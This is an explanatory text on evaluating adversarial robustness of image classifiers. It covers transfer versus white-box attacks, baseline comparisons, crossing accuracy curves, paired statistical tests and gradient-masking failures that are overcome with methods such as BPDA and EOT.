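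They suggested that the autoencoder added weaknesses of its own because they had trained it without reference to the classification task. They instead trained the classifier with a penalty on layers that react strongly to small changes in their inputs. They tested this network with fresh examples too, which still fooled it on every image but needed 8% to 27% more distortion than before. That gain is modest and may be overstated, because the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

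### White-box and transferred examples on ImageNet

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found a larger gap between white-box and transferred examples on ImageNet in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). They tested an Inception v3 network that earlier researchers had adversarially trained with a single-step attack, a variant of FGSM aimed at the class the network considers least likely. Those researchers had found that multi-step attacks could fool the network but transferred poorly, and concluded that the network should resist attackers without access to its parameters.

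Tramèr and colleagues computed single-step adversarial examples on several networks, with an L∞ perturbation limit of 16/256, and tested each network on 10,000 images. The baseline and the hardened network each misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images.

| Examples computed on | Error of the baseline | Error of the hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.6% | 35.6% |
| Hardened network | 36.4% | 26.6% |

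Examples computed on the hardened network raised its error rate by only 4.6 points, while examples computed on the baseline raised it by 13.6. Examples from three other networks had about the same effect as the baseline's. In a broader test with several kinds of attack computed on other networks, the worst error rate was 40.8%. An attacker without access to the network could therefore do more damage than a single-step attack with access, so the earlier team's conclusion was wrong.

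The single-step attack failed on the hardened network because training had made the gradients near each image misleading (gradient masking). To get round this, Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel by half of ε in a random direction, then used the other half for an ordinary gradient step. They also tried an attack with two gradient steps. The next table shows each network's results on fresh examples.

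| Attack | Error of the baseline | Error of the hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The hardened network appears to be 43 points better than the baseline when the attack takes one gradient step, but the gap is 21.5 points when we use the strongest of the three attacks on each network. A fair comparison requires fresh examples from an attack that works on both networks.

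### Transfer between recent networks

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) studied transfer with a wider range of ImageNet networks, comparing ordinary versions of 36 architectures with versions hardened at an L∞ limit of 2/255. The transfer tests used examples computed on four small architectures and tested on eight larger ones, with 2,000 images, a limit of 16/255 and a multi-step attack designed to transfer well. This table gives average accuracy, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

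| Examples computed on | Accuracy of ordinary networks | Accuracy of hardened networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

All four figures come from transfer attacks, because the source and target were always different networks. Awad and colleagues also attacked the hardened networks directly, with 20 steps of PGD at smaller values of ε. At 5/255, this left four of the eight hardened targets with the following accuracies:

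| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under fresh PGD at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 64.9% | 9.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 68.6% | 11.8% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 58.8% | 6.3% |
| NASNetLarge | 63.5% | 12.8% |

True robust accuracy at 16/255 can't be higher than these figures, apart from sampling error. Yet the eight hardened networks averaged 48.1% accuracy on adversarial examples from ordinary networks, even though the perturbation limit was more than three times as large. An evaluator who relied on those examples would have greatly overestimated the hardened networks' robustness.

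A network's resistance to transferred examples also depends heavily on the kind of network used to make them. Hardened networks' accuracy fell from 48.1% to 13.2% when the examples came from hardened networks instead of ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues think this is because hardened networks rely on similar features. Their maps of which pixels influence a prediction show a hardened network responding to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responds more to feather texture and background. The maps illustrate this explanation but don't establish it.

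Tramèr and colleagues had found the reverse. Examples from their hardened network fooled ordinary networks less often than examples from other ordinary networks did. The training method probably explains much of the disagreement. If single-step training makes a network's gradients misleading, examples computed from them will also be weak against other networks. The two studies also used different attacks, which may have contributed.

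### What a fixed set of adversarial images measures

Testing a network on a fixed set of adversarial images takes little compute, since it needs only one forward pass per image and no attack. But the set loses most of its value as a test of robustness once someone trains a network on it, because training lowers the loss on those particular images and an attacker can choose any image within ε of the original. Suppose a developer retrains classifier A on its adversarial input, (0.3, 0.8, 0.1), and gets classifier B. B classifies that input correctly, but an attacker can still fool it with (0.3, 0.2, 0.7). For an MNIST image, a fixed set typically contains just one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, before clipping, that come from moving each of the 784 pixels up or down by ε.

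Keeping some adversarial images out of training doesn't solve this. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder successfully cleaned images it hadn't seen in training, because the same attack on the same classifier had produced similar noise in both groups. It even worked on images computed on other classifiers, with error rates between 2.2% and 9.2%.

Training can also make a network resistant to one attack method but leave it vulnerable to others. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors of artificially generated or altered faces after training them on adversarial images.

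| Images used in training | Success rate of PGD | Success rate of FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01% to 0.3% | 7.0% to 42.7% |
| FGSM | 7.9% to 72.0% | 0.05% to 1.4% |

FGSM is usually a weaker attack than PGD, but it was far more successful against the detectors trained on PGD images. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest one available beforehand.

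A fixed set of adversarial images measures resistance to an attacker who computed them on another network and has no access to the new one. For example, a company that replaces its image filter may expect people to resubmit images that fooled the old one. Testing the new filter on those images shows how many would still get through.

Training a network partly on adversarial examples computed on other networks can protect it against transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained two more Inception v3 networks this way, keeping the other networks fixed. The two networks' worst error rates under transfer attacks were 34.0% and 33.4%, compared with 40.8% for the earlier hardened network. Against white-box attacks that started with a random step or took several steps, their error rates were about the same as the earlier network's.

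A larger network trained in the same way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers submitted their images without access to the defences. A different defence eventually won, averaging 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks but only 11.8% against some of them. A defence can therefore have a high average accuracy and still fail nearly every time against a particular attack, even when the attacker has no access to the network.

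Researchers disagree about how much this kind of resistance matters. Tramèr and colleagues call it a reasonable and more achievable goal for deployed systems, and Yan and colleagues use transfer attacks because real attackers may not know a network's architecture or parameters. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum that does not show whether the defence will withstand later attacks. These positions are partly compatible, because an attacker can know how a defence works without having its parameters.

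The disagreement then depends on whether the parameters will stay secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a defence that relies on a secret only if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Parameters don't meet either condition well. Replacing them means retraining the network, and if the system returns its confidence in each prediction, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring the effect on the confidence. Success on a fixed set is therefore little evidence of how the network would fare against such an attacker.

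Failures on the set are more informative, because any image that fools the new network within ε is an adversarial example for it, whichever network the image was made to attack. The evaluator can therefore add the old images to her attacks and include their successes in the attack frontier, alongside the fresh examples.

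## Comparing a baseline with a hardened network

Suppose a hardened network keeps 50% accuracy at ε = 8/255. To find out how much of that comes from the hardening, the evaluator needs a second curve for a baseline, which is an ordinarily trained network. The evaluator runs the same attack procedure on the baseline, generating fresh adversarial examples. The difference between the curves at each ε is the measured effect of hardening, including any clean accuracy lost at ε = 0.

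### What the baseline can and cannot show

If the baseline keeps much of its accuracy under attack, there is probably a bug or the attack stopped too early. But an attack can reduce the baseline's accuracy to zero and still fail to find many of the hardened network's adversarial examples.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019 preprint, published 2020) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and seven defended ones with the same attack settings. The table shows accuracy (%) at an L∞ limit of 8/255 for the baseline and three of the defences. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when an attack changes its prediction. ADP trains several networks together and encourages differences in their predictions. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start.

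| Attack | Baseline | Mądry | TRADES | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 87.3 | 84.9 | 94.1 |
| FGSM | 21.6 | 56.0 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 56.5 | 60.6 | 28.7 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 12.2 |

DeepFool and BIM both reduced the baseline's accuracy to zero, so the baseline results did not show that DeepFool was the weaker attack. On ADP, DeepFool left more than twice as much accuracy as BIM did. On the Mądry network, it reduced accuracy no more than a single FGSM step did.

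If an attack fools the baseline on every test image, the baseline's true robust accuracy on those images is exactly 0%. The hardened network's measured accuracy is only an upper bound, so the true gap between the two networks is at most the measured gap. If the baseline keeps some accuracy, a stronger attack could lower either curve, so the measured gap may be too large or too small.

When the baseline's accuracy is zero, accuracy doesn't show how much harder the hardened network is to fool, so the evaluator can compare the sizes of the changes that fool each network. Under BIM, the median change that fooled each network in the benchmark was 0.002 for the baseline, 0.030 for the Mądry network and 0.037 for TRADES. That baseline median is about half of one brightness level, so a sweep that starts at 1/255 would miss most of the baseline's curve.

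### What to hold constant

A comparison isolates the effect of hardening only if the two networks differ in nothing else. They should have the same architecture, because size alone can improve robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks better than smaller ones.

Comparing networks with different architectures can also understate how much hardening reduces clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues report that their architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so hardening lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues shows a gap of only 5.3 points because its baseline was a ResNet-56, a narrower network with a clean accuracy of 92.6%.

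Both networks also need the same training data. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under L∞ in the tests by Scionis and colleagues came from a 2021 paper on training with generated images. Comparing it with a baseline trained only on the standard images would not separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the extra data. For the same number of passes through the data, adversarial training with a k-step attack takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training.

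The test images must also be new to both networks, because training images can greatly overstate the benefit of hardening. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 100% accurate under PGD on its training images but 45.8% on test images.

The choice of norm can reverse which of two networks is more accurate under attack, even when they share an architecture. Scionis and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 networks from the same 2021 paper, one trained against L∞ changes and the other against L2 changes. The table shows their accuracy (%) at the usual ε for each norm.

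| Norm used in training | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| L2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |

The L∞-trained network leads by 13 points under the norm it was trained for and trails by 39 under L1.

The evaluator should also attack both networks with equal effort. Because two training runs of the same method give different networks, the evaluator should train each kind several times from different random seeds.

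### A small comparison on Fashion-MNIST

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three versions of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with 20-step PGD at L∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2, with equal weight on clean and altered images. Durgule then attacked all three on the 10,000 test images, using 20 steps of size ε/4 from each of three random starts.

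| Network | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Hardening lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points at a training ε of 0.1 and by 7.2 points at 0.2. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks the system. Compared with the baseline, the network trained at 0.1 is 5.6 points less accurate on clean inputs and 73.0 points more accurate on adversarial inputs with changes of up to 0.1. If all errors are equally bad, it is the better choice when the adversarial share of inputs exceeds 5.6 / (5.6 + 73.0), or about 7%. The true threshold may be higher, because the 73.0-point gain is an upper bound.

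The network trained at ε = 0.1 has almost no resistance at ε = 0.2. Its accuracy falls by 65 points between those two values, while the accuracy of the network trained at ε = 0.2 falls by only 7. The second network might also collapse beyond its training ε, but the table ends at 0.2. A sweep should extend past the largest training ε among the networks being compared.

The table's measurements of the baseline are too widely spaced to draw a curve. The baseline's accuracy reaches zero somewhere below ε = 0.1, but a straight line between the first two points would put accuracy at about 46% at ε = 0.05, where the table has no measurement.

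Durgule held the architecture, data and attack settings constant, but training differed slightly, stopping after five rounds without improvement for the baseline and after seven for the hardened networks. For each network, Durgule kept the version with the best clean accuracy on validation data, which may not be the most robust version. Durgule used three random seeds but reported no spread between them, and results such as "835/10000 correct" suggest that the table describes a single run. PGD was the only attack, so a stronger set of attacks might lower the hardened networks' accuracy.

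### Comparing loss at the wrong ε

Durgule also asked whether the loss during an attack shows how robust a network is. For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, he recorded the loss after every PGD step from a single random start. The baseline's loss rose quickly, while the losses of the two hardened networks followed similar, much lower paths. The hardened networks' average final losses were 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concluded that networks with similar loss paths can differ greatly in robustness.

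However, the paths came from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had similar accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%) as well as similar losses. A fair test of the claim would compare the losses at ε = 0.2. Durgule also recorded those paths but reports only the ones at 0.1.

The paper recommends instead counting the steps before the network first gives a wrong answer, because this measure separated the networks more clearly. At ε = 0.1, however, it can do little to separate the hardened networks, because about 85% of correctly classified images survived the full attack on one and 89% on the other (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy). The share of images that survive every step is also another form of robust accuracy, so the measure partly repeats the result it is meant to explain.

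Gradient directions give better support for Durgule's general warning, because a diagnostic based on them differed greatly between two networks of nearly equal measured robustness. The diagnostic is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the first successive steps, it averaged 0.76 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 on the one trained at 0.2.

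The low similarity may also mean that the attack was less effective on the network trained at 0.2. If the gradient changes direction sharply after one step, the loss is strongly curved, and a 20-step search can miss adversarial examples. That could account for part of this network's 2.3-point lead at ε = 0.1, which is surprising because the other network was trained at that size. Durgule notes that the loss levelled off before the last step, but this can happen even when better adversarial examples remain. Repeating the attack with more restarts and a second loss function would show whether the lead is real.

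### Accuracy beyond the training ε

Some of the earliest accuracy curves for adversarially trained networks fall sharply beyond the training ε. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at an L∞ limit of 0.3 and their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, then attacked them with PGD at limits up to 0.5 and 30/255. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3, because adversarial training lowers the loss only on perturbations within the training limit and does nothing to prevent errors just outside it.

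They also observed that accuracy at every ε below the training value was at least as high as at the training value. This is reassuring about the attack but gives no further information about the networks, because true robust accuracy never falls as ε gets smaller.

The paper's plots cover only the hardened networks, so they don't show how much hardening helps at each ε. For the ordinary MNIST network, the paper gives accuracy under attack at only one ε. The CIFAR-10 plot for L2 attacks ends at 100, presumably in brightness levels, which is about 0.39 on the 0-to-1 scale and below today's usual limit of 0.5.

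The L2 curve for MNIST has since turned out to be much too high. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy even at an L2 limit of 4.5, although they had trained the network only against L∞ changes. But FMN later needed a median L2 change of just 1.23 to fool this network, so its accuracy on those test images was at most 50% at that size and no higher at 4.5. A baseline curve would not have exposed the error, since PGD could have worked well on the ordinary network and badly on the hardened one.

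### Curves that cross

The accuracy curves of Durgule's two hardened networks cross between ε = 0 and 0.1. The network trained at 0.1 is 1.6 points more accurate at ε = 0 but 2.3 points less accurate at 0.1. When curves cross like this, which network is more robust depends on the perturbation size.

In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the lead between TRADES and the Mądry network changes at least twice as the perturbation grows. The Mądry network leads by 2.4 points on clean images. TRADES leads by 8.5 points under BIM at ε = 8/255 and is still ahead at ε = 0.05, but the Mądry network is ahead again at ε = 0.15.

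The crossing at small ε probably matters more in practice, because the one at large ε is at 0.15, or about 38/255, where many CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise. TRADES is the better choice if more than about 22% of inputs are adversarial at 8/255, by the same calculation as for Fashion-MNIST.

Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can also change with the number of attack steps. They therefore plot a second curve, of accuracy against the number of steps at a fixed ε, and count a network that withstands 100 steps as more resistant than one that fails after ten. That distinction is useful if the attacker has limited computation. Robust accuracy, however, depends only on the lowest accuracy found, regardless of how many steps the attack took.

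Crossing accuracy curves also explain the rank changes that Scionis and colleagues found among recent networks. They saw only one L∞ pair change places beyond the usual ε, and both networks were trained on ImageNet. The one that led by 54.1% to 45.3% in accuracy at ε = 4/255 fell behind at larger perturbations.

Some of the large rank changes under L2 may reflect small differences in accuracy. At the usual L2 limit, seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a change of less than five points could move a network six places. Areas under the curves are more informative here. If one network has lower accuracy than another at the usual ε but a larger area, it must have higher accuracy at some other ε, so the curves cross.

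Under L2, a network can be much less accurate than another at one perturbation size and still have a larger area under its accuracy curve. At ε = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes was 70.3% accurate, and one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together was 58.9% accurate. The second network nevertheless had a slightly larger area. The L1-trained network ranked 14th by accuracy at ε = 0.5 but third by area. The five networks with the largest L2 areas were all trained against L1 or L2 changes. Many L∞-trained networks do well at ε = 0.5 but lose accuracy quickly as ε increases, so ranking networks at that size favours them.

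Under L∞, the published areas imply crossings in eight more pairs, four on each dataset. The accuracy gap at the usual ε was less than three points in all eight, and in one it was a single image out of 1,000. The areas don't show where the curves cross, but if any of these crossings lie beyond the usual ε, the researchers' count of one is too low, though they may have counted only clear reversals. An L∞ ranking at the usual ε is therefore a reasonable guide for networks more than about three points apart, at least in this group, but an L2 ranking is not.

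### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank networks without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. It compares each network with an imaginary one that matches the most robust network in the pool on each image. For each image, they measure the smallest change that fools each network and keep the largest of these distances. The accuracy curve for these distances is the defence frontier, and a network's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

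A pool of two networks and four images shows the calculation:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.050 | 0.80 |
| Network Q | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.64 |
| Frontier | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.0625 | 1 |

The average distance equals the area, so P's index is 0.050/0.0625 = 0.80. P is the best network in the pool, but it scores below 1 because Q is more robust on images 1 and 3.

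Suppose a third network joins the pool, with distances of 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.12. The frontier's average rises to 0.085, so P's index falls to 0.59 and Q's to 0.47, although neither network has changed. Every network's area is divided by the same number, so the index ranks networks as their areas do, and the pool affects only the scores. Indexes from different pools aren't comparable, which is why Scionis and colleagues fix and publish a reference pool.

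The defence frontier is also sensitive to failed attacks. It keeps the largest distance for each image, so a single missed adversarial example on one network can raise the frontier and lower every other network's index. If the attack finds no adversarial example for an image on one network, the distance is infinite and the index is meaningless. The attack frontier is less sensitive because it keeps the smallest distance, so one strong attack corrects a weak one.

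The L0 results show a milder form of this. When the ensemble grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, the index of the network trained against three norms rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. Extra queries can only shorten measured distances, so the network's own area can't have grown, and the frontier's area must have shrunk by about 6% or more. One of the two L0-trained networks fell from third place to fourth because the short attack had overstated its robustness. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm gave the same ranking at all three query budgets.

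All 30 networks in the pool are hardened, so the index can show which has the largest area but not how much any of them gained from hardening. Adding an unhardened baseline for each architecture would make it possible to measure that gain without changing the order of the hardened networks.

### Testing a difference on paired inputs

Suppose two networks tested on the same 1,000 images have accuracies of 62.3% and 60.1% under attack, a gap smaller than either figure's margin of error. The evaluator can still test the difference by looking only at the images that one network classified correctly under attack and the other did not, because the rest don't affect the difference.

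Let a be the number of images that only the first network classifies correctly under attack, and b the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is (a − b)/n, and its approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

The same two accuracies can give different verdicts:

| Correct under attack on both | Only the first | Only the second | Difference | Margin |
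|---|---|---|---|---|
| 590 | 33 | 11 | 2.2 points | ±1.3 |
| 500 | 123 | 101 | 2.2 points | ±2.9 |

In the top row, the networks mostly fail on the same images, and the first does clearly better on the images where their results differ. If they were equally robust, a split as uneven as 33 to 11 would happen less than 1% of the time. In the bottom row, the difference could easily come from the choice of images. An evaluator should therefore save the result for every image, because the two accuracies alone don't distinguish these cases.

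An evaluator can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two whole accuracy curves. With 1,000 test images, she draws 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, recomputes both curves on that sample and subtracts one from the other. Each draw must use the same images for both networks to keep the comparison paired. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences at each ε gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference at that ε. With many values of ε, some differences will look significant by chance, so she should choose which values matter before seeing the results.

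To confirm that two accuracy curves cross, the evaluator needs one network to lead clearly at one ε and the other to lead clearly at another. The crossing in Durgule's table meets this standard even without pairing. On 10,000 images, the leads were 1.6 points at ε = 0 and 2.3 points at ε = 0.1, and the margins of error for these differences are about ±1.0 and ±1.2 points. The curves would probably still have crossed with different test images.

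This result applies only to the two trained networks. To compare the training methods, the evaluator should train a pair of networks from each of several seeds and treat each pair's difference as one observation. Suppose three pairs give leads of 1, 2 and 4 points. The average lead is 2.3 points, but with only three observations the 95% margin is about ±3.8, so the next pair could well show no lead. More test images would not help, because most of the uncertainty comes from training.

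### Ordering two upper bounds

Attacks take a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues propose a rule for rejecting a poor candidate before testing it in full. After testing an established network with their 12,000-query ensemble, an evaluator tests the candidate on the same images with the 4,000-query version. If the candidate's accuracy curve already lies below the established network's, she rejects the candidate, because more queries cannot raise its curve.

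In one L∞ example, the candidate is the CIFAR-10 network trained against three norms. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it was 36.0% accurate after 4,000 queries, while the established network, which had the highest L∞ index, was 66.7% accurate after 12,000. The candidate's curve was lower throughout, so the evaluator could stop after a third of the queries.

The rule correctly predicts the full ensemble's result. Scionis and colleagues also conclude that the candidate is less robust at every perturbation size, but this doesn't follow, because both curves are upper bounds on true accuracy. Extra queries can't raise the candidate's curve, but a different attack might lower the established network's curve below it. For example, the established network could measure 60% with a true accuracy of 30%, while the candidate measures 50% with a true accuracy of 45%. The rule would then reject the candidate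 even though it is more robust.

In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the ranking of two defences, ADP and Convex, depends on the attack. At ε = 8/255, ADP had 56.0% accuracy under FGSM, while Convex, a defence designed to give provable robustness, had 36.6%. Under BIM, ADP fell to 12.2% but Convex only to 34.3%. An evaluator who used only FGSM at this ε would have chosen ADP, even though Convex was more accurate under BIM.

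A reversal is much less likely in the example from Scionis and colleagues. A new attack would have to fool the established network on more than 300 additional images out of 1,000 at 8/255. The network's accuracy was 66.5% under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, and almost the same under the ensemble. Hardened networks have lost 30 points of accuracy under later attacks, but mostly when the original attacks were weak.

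The rule also rarely applies when the candidate has higher clean accuracy than the established network, because the candidate's curve starts higher. To reject such a candidate, the evaluator must compare the curves only at the values of ε that matter for her use. Scionis and colleagues suggest comparing the areas under the curves as a further check.

An evaluator can establish which network is more robust at a given ε only if an upper bound on one network's robust accuracy is below a lower bound on the other's, and a lower bound requires a proof. Without a proof, she should use her remaining queries to attack the network with the higher measured accuracy, because those attacks can show that its lead was false. Further attacks on the other network can only widen the gap.

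## How a failed attack makes a network look robust

High measured accuracy can come from a robust network or from a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack's result alone doesn't show which. One cause of weak attacks is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. The measured curve then stays high while the ideal curve falls. Running the same attack for longer may not help, so the evaluator has to work out what is wrong with the gradients.

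### Components without a useful gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the linear classifier from the FGSM example. That classifier computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and is right when the score is positive. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) still scores 0.9. Rounding removes any tiny change to the input, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The evaluator would record this input as robust at every ε, unless a random start fooled the classifier.

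But the altered input (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) still scores −0.15, as it did without the defence. Rounding even makes the classifier slightly easier to fool. The undefended classifier withstood changes up to 0.257, but now a change just over 0.25 is enough, because rounding moves the input the rest of the way.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced a remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, so the predictions are those of the defended network. On the backward pass, it substitutes a similar function for the part that lacks a useful gradient. Rounding barely changes its input, so the attack can replace it with the identity function. This gives the gradient (2, −1, 0.5), and a single step of 0.3 fools the classifier.

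The substitute gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless against some defences.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, pixels of 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. The designers wrote their own attack for these encoded values. At an L∞ limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, it left 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass, and lowered these figures to 0% and 30%, respectively.

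They also plotted accuracy against ε for the ordinary network and for networks with the encoding alone, adversarial training alone, and both. The encoding alone gave little benefit. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50% at ε = 0.031, and the combination did worse. The designers had trained the combined network against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

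A network's gradients can also be correct but useful only over a tiny distance. In a defence called k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A very small change to the image alters which outputs are kept, and this makes the loss jump. The gradient gives the slope of the loss between jumps but no information about the jumps themselves.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) overcame this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which reveals the overall slope. The defence's designers had reported 13.1% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or 50.0% with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

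### Saturation and underflow

Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change any prediction, because the largest logit stays the largest, so it doesn't change the ideal robustness curve either. But it can stop PGD completely if the attack uses cross-entropy loss.

PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit before the gradient with respect to the pixels. For cross-entropy, the logit gradient is the class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the true class. The table shows the values as stored in single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, with the true class first.

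| Logits | Probabilities | Gradient for each logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 1, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the true probability of the second class is about e⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The smallest positive number in single precision is roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or e⁻¹⁰³, so the computer stores the probability as zero (underflow). The gradient is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the pixels. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it stays where it started.

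With exact arithmetic, the gradient would be tiny but not zero, and taking its sign would give a full-sized step. The attack fails only because the number format rounds the gradient to zero. Double precision can represent positive numbers down to about e⁻⁷⁴⁵, which is still not small enough here.

The middle row shows a milder problem. The true class's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, which makes the gradient for that class's logit zero (saturation). The attack can still raise the second class's logit, but it has no gradient for directly lowering the true class's.

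In single precision, the second-highest class's probability rounds to zero when its logit is more than about 104 below the highest. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 makes this happen for every image whose top two logits originally differed by more than about 0.1. PGD can still fool the few images that start very close to the decision boundary. The measured curve therefore falls a little at small ε and then stays nearly flat, even though the ideal curve keeps falling.

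The evaluator can easily fix this by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss, or by using the difference of logits as the loss, since its gradient is always −1 for the true class and +1 for the strongest wrong class.

Tramèr and colleagues found abnormal logits in a CIFAR-10 defence that replaced cross-entropy with another training loss. The largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, a gap too large for single precision. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered measured accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so limited precision was only part of the problem. The defence assigns each class a fixed target vector and chooses the class whose target is closest to the image's features. An attack that moved the features directly towards each wrong target lowered accuracy to less than 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

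Another defence combined many networks, each of which sorted the classes into two groups, and compared their outputs with a code for each class. Its software applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in sequence, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The designers' accuracy curve was still at nearly 40% at an L∞ limit of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image the same grey.

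The designers saw accuracy fall as ε grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because accuracy never reached zero. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked the difference of logits, which lowered accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class from five random starts and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the network at any step, which lowered accuracy to below 5%.

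Small gradients can weaken an attack even when they don't underflow. One team's version of L∞ PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient produced a small step. The gradient of cross-entropy can be below 10⁻⁵ when a network is confident and close to 1 when it is unsure. At ε = 0.1, this attack fooled the team's defence 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy as the loss, but more than 32% of the time with the difference of logits. The team told Tramèr and colleagues that it had left out the sign deliberately.

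### Random defences

Some defences randomly change the image or the network each time they classify an input. The gradient from one run reflects only that run's random change, and the attack may need a different perturbation for the next run.

Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 0.1, but each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the gradient from a single draw is right 54% of the time, so a PGD step moves nearly as many pixels the wrong way as the right way. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, and the sign is then right 84% of the time. If every pixel behaves like this, the net progress per step rises from 8% to 68% of what the exact average gradient would give.

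Athalye and colleagues call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attack computes the gradient under several new random draws and uses the average. The table shows how five random defences performed when evaluators accounted for the randomness. The first three results come from Athalye and colleagues and the last two from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | What is random | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
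|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning (CIFAR-10) | Which units the network switches off | Tested with one gradient step only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | The size and position of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations (ImageNet) | Which pixels or patches the defence replaces | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| ME-Net (CIFAR-10) | Which pixels the defence drops before reconstructing the image | 35% | 15% |
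| Mixup inference (CIFAR-10) | Which other images the defence blends in | About 57% | 43.9% |

Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing, thought it computationally impossible to attack all the possible resizings, so they attacked a small fixed set. Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting perturbations worked only on that set. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the quilting defence, replied that it may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. This may be true, but it would only show robustness against a less informed attacker.

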